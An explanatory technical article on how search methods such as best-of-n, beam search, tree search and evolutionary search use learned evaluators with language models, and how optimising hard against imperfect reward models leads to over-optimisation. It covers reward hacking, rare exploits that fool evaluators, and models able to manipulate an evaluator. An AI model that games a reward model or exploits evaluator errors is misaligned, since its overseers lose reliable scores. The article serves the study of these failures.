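# Combining search with large language models, and the limits of optimising learned evaluators

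## Language models, search methods and evaluators

A large language model is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that writes one small piece at a time. Search here means having the model produce many complete or partial outputs and using scores to decide which to extend, keep or return, not looking things up on the web. The evaluator, which assigns the scores, may be a proof checker, a set of software tests, a second model trained for the purpose, or the same model prompted to grade its own work. Most of the search methods come from older work on game playing and planning, and developers now apply them to mathematics, programming and tasks in which a model operates a computer. The gains can be large, but most evaluators are imperfect, so an intensive search for high scores will also find outputs whose scores are high by mistake.

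### How a model yields candidates

A language model generates text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token, based on the prompt and the text so far. The surrounding program draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A second run on the same prompt will usually give a different answer. Developers can have the program always take the most likely token instead, but this gives only one answer, which is not necessarily a good one.

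A candidate may therefore be a single token, a step of reasoning or a complete answer. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) argued for an intermediate unit, called a thought. A thought should be small enough for the model to produce varied and promising options, and big enough for an evaluator to judge where it leads. A thought was a word or two in the crossword task, a whole plan in the writing task, and one line of arithmetic in the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24.

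A single sampled answer can be wrong even when the model is able to produce a correct one, partly because early mistakes are hard to undo. When GPT-4 worked through the Game of 24 step by step, Yao and colleagues found that about 60% of its attempts could no longer succeed after the first step, which can be as short as "4 + 9". This problem is less severe than it was in 2023, because newer models write long working before they answer and can correct themselves within it. The other reason is chance. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, a single answer will probably be wrong, but twenty independent attempts will include at least one correct answer about 88% of the time.

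The gap persists in recent models. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 nano on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software. The model repaired 67.0% of the faults in one attempt, and eight attempts included a correct repair for 79.0%. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave the larger model GLM-5.2 a hundred command-line tasks. Its success rate was 72.8% for a single attempt, and it solved 92.0% of the tasks at least once in 32 attempts. *ScaleDiag* (2026) reports that when models locate where to click on a screen, always choosing the best of eight samples would raise accuracy by 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points, depending on the model.

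Researchers usually estimate the share solved at least once in k attempts, which many papers call pass@k, from a larger batch. If a model makes N attempts at a problem and C of them are right, the estimate for that problem is

1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k),

or one minus the proportion of k-sized subsets that contain no right answer. With ten attempts, two of them right, and k = 3, this gives 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53.

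But reaching that figure in practice requires picking out the right attempt. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9% of a set of competition mathematics problems at least once in 100 samples and 98.44% at least once in 10,000. When majority voting or a trained scoring model had to choose the final answer, the best improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. *ScaleDiag* gives one reason why voting fails. Voting favours the most popular region of the screen, but the correct spot often appeared only once or twice among the eight samples.

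### Four ways to search

Every system of this kind has a generator (the language model), an evaluator, and a search rule that determines where to use computation next. Developers can change each part separately, so a reported improvement may come from any of them.

Generating more candidates cannot make up for an evaluator that provides no information. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove this with an example in which all but one of M possible actions are good, and the generator samples uniformly from them regardless of which one is bad. Almost every sample is good, yet no number of samples reveals which action to avoid. A weak evaluator can be enough, however. If a judge prefers the better of two candidates with probability even slightly above one half, repeated votes will make the choice reliable. The proof assumes that the votes are independent and that the judge has this slight advantage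 on every such pair. If a judge consistently prefers some kind of wrong answer, the second assumption fails, and repeated votes would only make the mistake more certain.

Best-of-n is the simplest search rule, and its only adjustable setting is n, the number of answers sampled. The model samples n complete answers independently, the evaluator scores each one, and the program returns the answer with the highest score.

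Beam search keeps a fixed number b of partial answers. At each step, the model proposes several continuations of each, the evaluator scores all the results, and the program keeps only the best b. Yao and colleagues, who call their version breadth-first search, used b = 5 for the Game of 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model might propose 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. The evaluator then estimates whether these numbers can still make 24. They can, because 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24. Beam search saves the computation needed to finish hopeless partial answers, but it permanently loses a good one that happens to score too low.

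Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS, does not discard branches in this way. It builds a tree whose root is the question and whose nodes are partial answers, and it grows the tree in rounds:

1. Select. Starting from the root, the program moves at each fork to the child with the highest selection score, until it reaches a node without children.
2. Expand. The language model writes several possible next steps from that node, and each becomes a new child.
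3. Evaluate. The program estimates how well an answer would turn out from there. It can have the model finish the answer and score the result, which is called a rollout, or it can ask a model trained to predict the outcome from the unfinished text.
4. Back up. The program adds the estimate to the running average of every branch on the path back to the root, and raises each visit count by one.

The selection score is what balances promise against neglect. In AlphaZero, the program with which DeepMind mastered Go, chess and shogi, it is

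Q + c · P · √N(parent) / (1 + N(child)).

Q is the average of the estimates backed up through the branch so far. P is the probability the generator gave to that step before any search. N counts visits, and c sets how much weight untried branches receive. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that P makes the search favour moves that looked promising at the outset, while the visit counts make it favour moves it has rarely tried.

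Suppose a fork has two branches and c = 1. Branch A has Q = 0.6, P = 0.5 and 8 visits; branch B has Q = 0.4, P = 0.5 and 1 visit. The parent has 9 visits, and the square root of 9 is 3. A scores 0.6 + 0.5 × 3/9, or about 0.77. B scores 0.4 + 0.5 × 3/2 = 1.15, so the search tries B next although its average is lower. If this visit returns an estimate of 0, B's average falls to 0.2 and its visits rise to 2, so its score falls to about 0.73. A now scores about 0.78, so the search goes back to A. If the visit had returned 0.8 instead, B would have scored about 1.13 and the search would have visited it again.

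In the original AlphaZero, c grows slowly as the search proceeds, whereas *AlphaViT* (2024), a later game-playing program, holds it constant. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses an older formula without P, in which the second term is w·√(ln N(parent)/N(child)) and w plays the role of c. The choice of what to return at the end matters more. AlphaZero plays the most visited move. Hao and colleagues also considered this, but found that returning the path from the single round with the highest reward often worked best. However, the highest reward may rest on a single evaluation, so one mistakenly high score is more likely to decide the result than with visit counts, which reflect many evaluations.

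Evolutionary search starts with a pool of complete candidates. The program scores each, picks some of the better ones, gives these to the language model and asks for an improved version. It then scores the results, adds the good ones to the pool, drops weak ones and repeats the process. Some tree searches work similarly. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which every node is a complete solution and every edge is a rewrite. Unlike best-of-n, which chooses among answers the model would have written anyway, evolutionary search feeds high-scoring candidates back to the model, so an error that the evaluator rewards in one round can become the starting point of the next.

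### What does the scoring

Evaluators range from programs that apply fixed rules to trained models that estimate quality. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows by the rules of its logic. It is not trained, and its verdict on the proof itself is as close to infallible as evaluators get. But a person or model must first state the problem in formal language, and a valid proof based on a faulty statement can establish the wrong thing. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tested how well models write such statements for programming problems. In three runs, those by gpt5.3-codex passed all the checks on between 55.9% and 57.8% of problems.

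Test suites and scoring programs run the candidate and record what happens. They need no training, but their quality depends on the cases their writers thought of. Sunkaraneni and colleagues note that the tests available during a search may give useful evidence without certifying that a repair is correct. A wrong output that the evaluator accepts is a false positive. Rules that compare an answer with a known solution can also reject correct answers. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) gives the example of a rule that does not recognise "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as the same.

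The remaining evaluators are themselves trained models. They are learned evaluators, and they can be wrong in ways that their makers did not choose.

An outcome reward model gives one score to a complete solution. In mathematics, developers train it on solutions marked right or wrong by their final answers, so a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning counts as a good example. For tasks with no right answer, such as summarising or general assistance, they train it on pairs of responses with a person's verdict on which is better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies models of this sort. Such a model learns to predict the verdict, and may do so from features, such as length, that are merely correlated with quality.

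A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Developers can pay people to label steps as right or wrong, but this is slow, so many now generate the labels automatically. In the usual method, which V and colleagues describe, a step counts as correct if the language model can reach a valid final answer from it within a fixed number of tries. This mislabels wrong steps from which the model happens to recover, and correct steps in problems that are too hard for it.

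A value model predicts from a partial output how good the finished output will be. In *AlphaZero-like Tree-Search Can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained one on the language model's own attempts at practice problems, using the final results to set a target for every step. A process reward model instead scores whether each step is correct, so it should give a true but useless step a high score, while a value model should give it a low one. This distinction blurs when the process reward model is trained on automatically generated labels, because those labels measure whether the language model goes on to reach the right answer. A value model trained on ordinary attempts may be less reliable during search, which can reach partial outputs that the language model would seldom write by itself.

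The last kind of evaluator is the prompted judge, a general language model instructed to grade. It needs no special training, so it is easy to set up. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 label each partial sum as sure, maybe or impossible. Hao and colleagues asked their model whether a step was correct and used the probability of the word "Yes" as the score. Such judges can be far too generous. In one task examined by Suvarna and colleagues, the small model Qwen3.5-9B marked 31 of its own 32 attempts as successes when only one had succeeded. Even so, using a judge improved results across their full set of a hundred tasks. A random pick from Qwen's attempts passed 42.0% of the time, Qwen's own pick 54.2% and GLM-5.2's pick 64.6%. A perfect judge would have reached 85.0%.

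### Goodhart's law

The evaluator produces a proxy score, which stands in for the true score, the actual quality of the output that the user wants. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Over-optimisation is the stage at which more effort raises the proxy score but lowers the true score.

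Scott Garrabrant's 2017 essay *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguished four ways a proxy measure can fail when it is optimised. Its examples use height as a proxy for basketball ability. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) developed the four categories further in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

- Regressional: the proxy is the true quality plus some error, so whoever selects for the proxy selects partly for the error. Height does help, but a random seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best man of six foot three.
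- Extremal: at extreme values the old relationship no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together, but changing one does not change the other. A person who takes up basketball in order to grow taller will be disappointed.
- Adversarial: somebody with other aims learns what the measure is and games it. Hopeful players may lie about their height.

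Regressional error affects every best-of-n selection, because the winner is likely to be an answer that the evaluator overrated. Garrabrant considers it the most benign of the four. The top-scoring answer is still the best bet, though it is less good than its score suggests. Extremal error is more dangerous. Gao and colleagues imagine a reward model trained only on cases where the longer answer is better. The model learns that longer is always better, and a hard enough search will find answers longer than any in its training data. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the more general point that typical outputs avoid this problem, but optimising too hard produces outputs outside the typical range.

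It is less clear how the causal variant applies to search. Garrabrant says that it disappears if one only samples and chooses, without acting on the proxy directly. By that criterion, best-of-n is immune, but an evolutionary search is not if the model pads its text to raise the evaluator's score. Gao and colleagues use the term more loosely. In their example, length and quality have a common cause, informativeness, so selecting for length yields longer answers that are no better. They add that in their experiments this would look much like regressional error. They set aside the adversarial variant because, they say, their GPT-3-series models were not capable enough to manipulate an evaluator. That reasoning was sound in 2022 but has become less so with each new generation of models.

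The same problems can arise when developers train language models against evaluators, commonly by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. In *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain that training changes the model's weights and so affects every later answer, whereas search leaves the weights as they are and improves one answer to one problem. Both maximise the proxy, and Gao and colleagues found over-optimisation in both when they applied them to the same kind of reward model. The two methods can also be combined. Feng and colleagues used the results of their tree search as new training data. In such a loop, if the search finds an output that the evaluator wrongly scores highly, training can make the model more likely to produce similar outputs.

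### From AlphaZero to language models

AlphaZero's search relies on a single neural network, which supplies both the move probabilities P and an estimate of each position's value, as the review *Beyond Games* (2023) explains. A language model already provides something like P because it assigns probabilities to continuations, but it has no built-in estimate of value. The papers that applied tree search to language models in 2023 differ mainly in the source of that estimate.

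In May, Yao and colleagues obtained an evaluator by prompting the language model to reason in words about each partial solution. They pointed out that earlier search programs had relied on scoring rules that were either programmed, as in the chess machine Deep Blue, or learned, as in DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. They searched with the beam method above or a depth-first variant that follows the most promising line and backtracks when the score drops too low, and they left MCTS for later. The result that drew attention was the rise in GPT-4's success rate on the Game of 24 from 4% to 74%.

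Hao and colleagues did use MCTS that same month, in a method called Reasoning via Planning. Their language model also predicted the situation after each step, such as the arrangement of a set of toy blocks after a move. They scored steps using the model's probability for the step, the agreement among several sampled answers, the model's assessment of its own work, or a rule written for the task. Later that year, Feng and colleagues replaced the prompting with a trained value model and a trained outcome reward model, in a system called TS-LLM. This made the method usable with small models, from 125 million to 7 billion parameters, and with trees up to 64 steps deep. By their count, the earlier systems had reached depths of 10 and 7.

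In Go, the rules determine who has won when a game ends, so value estimates are eventually checked against a real result. TS-LLM does not always have this check. It gives a finished answer its true reward if that can be computed, and otherwise uses the outcome reward model's score. In the latter case, the search may rely entirely on learned estimates.

Whether borrowing these search methods helps language models is therefore an empirical question. Beating a single answer is weak evidence for tree search, because best-of-n does that too, so the two should be compared using the same amount of compute. A gain on the task the evaluator was built for may not carry over to other tasks. Measuring how far an evaluator can be optimised before quality starts to fall requires the true score, which isn't available in ordinary use.

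## What theory predicts when the highest-scoring output is chosen

If we assume how an evaluator's errors behave, we can calculate how searching harder affects the true score without measuring that score. Ordinary random error only reduces the gains. Rare, very large errors can eliminate them, and errors that grow as outputs become more unusual can make the chosen output worse than a single sample.

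### Independent noise

Let V be the true score of an output, X the evaluator's error, and U = V + X the proxy score. Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0. Write b for Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)). The covariance of V with U is Var(V), and so is the covariance of bU with U, so the difference V − bU has no covariance with U. For jointly normal variables this means independence: the proxy score carries no information about V − bU, whose mean stays at 0. Hence the expected true score of an output with proxy score u is

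E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

Suppose the true score and the noise both have variance 1, and n = 1,000. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24. The proxy score has a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's proxy score averages about 4.6. Its expected true score is half that, about 2.3, whereas a perfect evaluator would pick an output with an average true score of about 3.2. If the noise variance rises to 4, the winner's average proxy score rises to about 7.2 while its expected true score falls to about 1.4, so a high winning score can be a sign of a noisy evaluator.

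Here the expected true score is only a fixed fraction of the proxy score. But the proxy score keeps rising with more search, so the expected true score never falls. Gao and colleagues prove the formula for normally distributed noise, and an approximate version for any noise confined to a narrow range. They point out that such noise alone cannot explain why true scores fell in their experiments.

### Errors that make more search harmful

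Two small changes to the example are enough to produce a decline. In the first, the evaluator scores 999 outputs in 1,000 exactly and gives the remaining one a bonus unrelated to its quality. The bonuses are huge and vary widely in size, so whenever any of the samples have one, the sample with the largest bonus is chosen. Its expected true score is 0, the average for all outputs. The chance that none of n samples has a bonus is 0.999ⁿ.

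The second gives numbers for the case of a reward model that has learned to score longer answers higher without limit. Let L be an answer's length in standard deviations above the average. The proxy score is L, but the true score is L − L²/4, which peaks at L = 2. The table gives the expected true score of the chosen output in each case.

| n | Independent normal noise | Rare huge errors | Length beyond the training data |
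|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| 100,000 | 3.10 | 0.00 | −0.44 |

Up to n = 100, the evaluator with rare huge errors is the best of the three. A developer who tested it at that scale would have no warning of what happens at n = 10,000.

The rare bonuses are a crude version of a heavy-tailed error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses the case where only outputs whose proxy score passes a threshold are kept, and the threshold rises without limit. If the error is independent of the true score and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true score returns to the original model's average, because an extreme proxy score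 then nearly always comes from an extreme error on an ordinary output. If the error's tail is light enough and the true score has no upper limit, the expected true score instead grows without bound.

Errors that are independent of quality can bring the result back to average but no lower, however heavy their tails. A fall below the starting point, as in the length column, requires errors that favour bad outputs. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared light-tailed.

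They also show that a little dependence between the error and the true score can spoil the favourable result. In their example, true scores follow a standard normal distribution. Mediocre outputs, with true scores between −1 and 1, receive a normal error with variance 4, and the evaluator scores all others exactly. The error averages zero at every level of quality, and its tail is light. Yet nearly all the highest proxy scores go to mediocre outputs, because an error with a standard deviation of 2 produces extreme scores far more often than true quality with a standard deviation of 1. The paper gives 0 as the limit of the expected true score. The correct limit appears to be 1, since outputs at the upper edge of the mediocre band need the smallest error to reach a given proxy score. In either case, the search selects mediocre outputs, even though excellent ones exist and the evaluator scores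 them exactly.

### Limiting the distance from the original model

If the evaluator is reliable on ordinary outputs, one precaution is to stay close to them. The usual measure of closeness is the KL divergence, which is the average of a log ratio over the outputs that selection returns. The ratio is an output's probability after selection divided by its probability under the original model. The divergence is in nats if the logarithm is natural, and it is 0 if selection leaves every output's probability unchanged.

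For best-of-n the usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence of the highest-scoring of n samples from a single sample can be derived by ranking all possible outputs by proxy score. A single sample has a percentile u that is uniform between 0 and 1, while the percentile of the highest of n samples has density n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. At large n, each further nat requires almost three times as many samples.

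Many papers treat log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence between the best-of-n distribution and the original model. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is only an upper bound. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large n becomes, selection can at most return the better output every time, which gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n. It is nearly exact when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples, which is plausible for long answers but not for multiple-choice questions.

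The formula depends only on n, not on the evaluator, so choosing the output that comes last in alphabetical order moves the distribution just as far as choosing with an excellent reward model. Gao and colleagues also advise against using KL to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, because they found that reinforcement learning used far more KL for a similar amount of optimisation.

Best-of-n has a limit that reinforcement learning lacks. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that best-of-n returns only outputs that the original model wrote, so whether it finds a rare exploit depends on how often the model would produce it. An exploit with a one-in-a-million probability per sample has a 0.1% chance of appearing among 1,000 samples and about a 6% chance among 60,000.

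In reinforcement learning, developers often penalise or cap the KL divergence from the original model. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy score U is heavy-tailed under the original model, some altered model has an arbitrarily high average proxy score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The construction takes all outputs scoring above some level t and raises their combined probability to c/t. This raises the average score by at least roughly c, with a KL divergence of about (c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(U > t)].

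Suppose the chance of a score above t is t⁻³, and let c = 10. With t = 1,000, the altered model produces outputs scoring above t 1% of the time, and the divergence is about 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, it produces them once in 100,000 times, and the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. The average proxy score rises by at least about 10 in both cases. If the tail were exponential, e^(−t), the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 nats whatever the value of t, because extreme scores would be much rarer under the original model.

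Since the altered model behaves normally almost all the time, its average true score may be no better than before, and a KL limit would not reveal this. The theorem shows that such models exist, but it does not show that training will find one. Kwa and colleagues say that whether it does depends on the training dynamics, and they expect both the reward and the divergence to grow large under an ordinary KL penalty. They consider a fixed cap on KL more dangerous, because a model that has reached the cap can still raise its proxy score by making rare exploits more extreme and letting its ordinary outputs get worse.

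They then tested whether real reward models have heavy-tailed scores, using Starling 7B-alpha and a model based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's on Llama's texts looked approximately normal, while Starling's on random tokens were ambiguous. They also ran an optimiser that edits text token by token to raise Starling's score. Its best text scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but was very unlike Llama's writing. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by about 0.02. These results are reassuring about two models from 2023, but scores that look normal do not prove that the errors are harmless, and a better optimiser might have found higher-scoring text.

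Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward rules out the catastrophic case. Bounding is a drawback where true rewards are themselves heavy-tailed, as in stock trading, because a trading program with clipped rewards would receive the same reward for every loss beyond the limit. Bounding also doesn't help best-of-n, because compressing all scores into the range from 0 to 1 keeps their order, and the same output is chosen. A hard cap does change the selection by creating ties at the top, but it can't separate the good outputs from the bad among those tied. An evaluator that only passes or fails outputs is also bounded, and its false positives still limit accuracy.

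### How often the true-score curve can turn

The percentile description also gives the whole curve of true score against n. Let r(u) be the average true score of outputs at proxy percentile u. Best-of-n then has the expected true score

f(n) = ∫ r(u) · n·u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

Suppose the evaluator ranks the lowest 95% of outputs correctly, but the 5% it scores highest are worthless, so that r(u) = u up to 0.95 and 0 beyond. Then f(n) = n/(n + 1) · 0.95^(n+1). This is 0.45 at n = 1, peaks at 0.62 at n = 4 and falls below 0.01 by n = 100. An evaluator can therefore be right about nearly all of the model's outputs and still be safe to use only when n is very small.

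*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls the best setting in such a case the hacking threshold. Beyond it, the true score falls although the proxy score and the KL divergence continue to rise. The paper's main theorem is that, for a family of selection methods that includes best-of-n and for any bounded true score, the curve is either monotone or has a single turning point. Four shapes are possible: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and steady decline. According to the paper, the slope of r at the two ends determines which one occurs. For example, a rise followed by a fall requires r to slope upwards at the lowest percentiles and downwards at the highest.

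The theorem bears the title "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but steady improvement is one of the shapes it allows, so it does not imply that decline must come. It also seems too strong as stated. Suppose outputs are good, with a true score of 1, when their proxy percentile is between 30 and 70 or above 99, and bad, with a true score of 0, otherwise. The chance that best-of-n returns a good output is

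0.7ⁿ − 0.3ⁿ + 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

This equals 0.41 at n = 1, 0.42 at n = 2, 0.12 at n = 10 and 0.63 at n = 100, so the curve rises, falls and rises again. Rounding off the example's sharp edges slightly would barely change these numbers, so the edges don't cause this shape. If r also slopes slightly upward at both ends, the rule about slopes predicts steady improvement, but the curve still drops from 0.42 to 0.12.

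The problem is in one step of the proof. Khalaf and colleagues write the slope of the curve as an average of r(u)·ψ(u, n), where ψ is positive for percentiles that become more likely as n grows and negative for those that become less likely. For best-of-n, ψ = 1/n + log u. Since r is never negative, the product changes sign at most once at any n. They then use Samuel Karlin's theorem that averaging a function with weights of this type cannot add sign changes as n varies. But the theorem applies to a fixed function, and r(u)·ψ(u, n) changes with n. For example, ψ crosses zero at the 37th percentile when n = 1, the 61st when n = 2 and the 90th when n = 10.

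The argument works if Karlin's theorem is applied to r(u) − c, for any constant c, because this function does not depend on n. If r rises to a single peak and then falls, r − c changes sign at most twice, from negative to positive and back. By the theorem, f − c also changes sign at most twice, and if it changes twice, it does so in the same order. A curve that fell and later rose again would break this pattern for some c, so f has at most one turning point. The missing condition is therefore that the true score, as a function of proxy-score rank, has at most one turning point. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves more generally that a best-of-n curve never has more turning points than the corresponding r. The result holds exactly even for curves estimated from a limited pool of responses to each prompt.

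A profile with several turns could plausibly arise if padded answers outscore plain correct ones while a few outstanding answers outscore both. A developer who stopped increasing n when accuracy fell would settle for 0.42 in the example above and never reach 0.63. Plotting the true score against the proxy rank on a test set would show whether accuracy could rise again at larger n, provided the pool is large enough to contain the top percentile.

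### Coverage and the limits of selection

These results take the ranked profile as given. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how good any method of selection could be if one knows only the evaluator's average error and how readily the model writes good outputs. The latter is the model's coverage. They measure it by comparing the model with an ideal distribution over outputs:

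C = the average, over outputs drawn from the ideal distribution, of (ideal probability) / (model's probability).

A large C means poor coverage. If the model answers correctly 4% of the time, and the ideal distribution contains only those correct answers in the same proportions, then each one is 25 times as likely under the ideal distribution as under the model, so C = 25.

The evaluator's error, ε², is its average squared error over outputs that the model ordinarily writes. Coverage matters because this average can hide large errors on rare outputs. Suppose that true scores run from 0 to 1 and that 4% of outputs are correct. An evaluator that is exact on every wrong answer and off by 0.5 on every correct one has an ε² of only 0.01, which is 4% of 0.25. Huang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the loss that such errors can cause. For any selection method, and any C of at least 16 that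 the model permits, there is a case in which the method falls short of the ideal by at least a quarter of √(C·ε²). With C = 25 and ε² = 0.01, that is 0.125, and no amount of computation removes it. The bound describes a worst case, so a particular evaluator may do much better.

For best-of-n they prove an upper bound on the shortfall with two parts. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, it is

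C/n + √(n·ε²).

The C/n part shrinks as n grows, because more samples make a good output more likely to be among them. The other part grows, because best-of-n can make an output up to n times as probable as it was under the model. If the evaluator overrates some rare outputs, their contribution to the average squared error can also grow up to n times. With ε² = 0.01, this part alone reaches 1 at n = 100. That is the full range of the scores, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out.

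In some constructed cases, best-of-n does lose about √(n·ε²), so the growth with n is not merely a weakness of the proof. Even with the ideal n, its worst-case loss is proportional to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves a loss proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, this is the difference between 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. The gap arises because raising n finds better candidates but also loosens the only restraint on exploiting the evaluator's errors.

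However, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal if the ideal distribution makes no output more than a moderate number of times as probable as the model does. Problems with a simple right or wrong answer meet this condition. The theory therefore gives no strong reason to replace best-of-n on ordinary mathematics benchmarks, as long as n is well chosen.

### Pessimistic rejection sampling

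The method that Huang and colleagues propose, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two jobs. The number of samples N sets the amount of computation, and a second number, β, sets how far the method trusts the evaluator. It works as follows:

1. Draw N outputs from the model and score them.
2. Find the cut-off λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over these outputs equals 1.
3. Give each output the weight w = max(0, (score − λ)/β), and compute M = (highest possible score − λ)/β, the largest weight any output could have.
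4. Draw outputs from the model again and consider them one by one, accepting each with probability w/M. Return the first one accepted. If all N fail, return one further draw unconditionally.

Suppose the scores in step 1 are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the highest possible score is 1, and β = 0.1. The cut-off is λ = 0.5, because the weights 0, 0, 1 and 3 average 1. The method always rejects outputs scoring 0.2 or 0.4, because their weights are 0. M is 5, so it accepts an output scoring 0.6 with probability 0.2 and one scoring 0.8 with probability 0.6. With β = 0.5, the cut-off drops to 0 and the four acceptance probabilities become 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A larger β makes the choice less dependent on the scores.

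M limits the damage because, however many samples the pessimistic method draws, it makes no output more than about M times as probable as it was under the model. M is roughly the score range divided by β. If an exploit has a probability of one in a million and a perfect proxy score, best-of-n with a million samples would return it about 63% of the time, while the pessimistic method with β = 0.1 would return it about ten times in a million. The method maximises the proxy score minus a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squares of the probability ratios and so restrains the large ratios that let rare errors do damage. A KL penalty uses the logarithms of those ratios and allows much larger ones.

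Huang and colleagues prove that, with the right β, the method matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. Choosing that β requires knowing C and ε², which users generally do not know. For any fixed β, the true score may still decline somewhat as N grows, but never below a guaranteed level.

In their experiments, the pessimistic method's advantage appeared mainly with a weak evaluator. On the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, with the small model Phi-3-Mini and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n with 8,192 samples lowered accuracy by 5.6% in relative terms compared with a single sample, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%, a difference within the margin of error. The comparison also used the best β for the pessimistic method but kept n very large for best-of-n.

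Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that limiting the whole distribution is too conservative, because it holds back unusual outputs whether or not the evaluator misjudges them. They apply pessimism to each output separately. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representations of ordinary responses, then subtract a multiple of the network's error from the proxy score. The error is larger on unusual responses, so these are penalised more. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, plain best-of-n peaked at 79.3% accuracy and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was 81.1% at n = 512.

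Their results on the reasoning benchmark BigBench-Hard, for which they had not trained the small network, are harder to interpret. Plain best-of-n fell from 17.3% to 1.7%, and best-of-n with the penalty fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most ordinary response gave 22.9% at its peak and 22.1% at n = 512. Using the reward model's scores was therefore worse than ignoring them, and no rule for combining them could have helped much. The penalty also cannot distinguish an exploit from a correct but unusual answer.

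### What changes in tree search

Most of these results assume that a fixed model writes complete outputs independently and an evaluator then chooses among them. In tree search, the scores influence what the model writes next, so several of these assumptions fail.

The failure of the cap on probability is the easiest to quantify. Suppose a simple search builds an answer in five steps of equal length, sampling ten candidates for each step and keeping the highest-scoring. It generates as much text as best-of-10, but it can make each step up to ten times as probable, and so a complete answer up to 10⁵ = 100,000 times as probable. The KL bounds for the steps add up to 7.0 nats, about the same as for best-of-3,000, whereas the bound for best-of-10 is 1.4. Beirami and colleagues extend their bound to selection block by block and observe that it generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward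 and KL with a tenth as many samples. This saves computation when the evaluator is good, but when it is flawed, the search also reaches the harmful range with fewer samples. Replacing n with 100,000 in √(n·ε²), with ε² still at 0.01, raises the error term from 0.3 to about 32. Since the scale runs only from 0 to 1, the guarantee no longer rules out any outcome.

The error ε² is an average over complete outputs that the model samples without guidance from any score. Tree search relies on judgements of partial outputs and steers towards ones the model would seldom reach alone, so an evaluator that is accurate on ordinary samples may be less accurate inside the tree. Evolutionary search moves further from ordinary samples, because the model writes each new candidate with earlier winners in its prompt. An exploit can then appear often even if the model would rarely have produced it from the original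 question.

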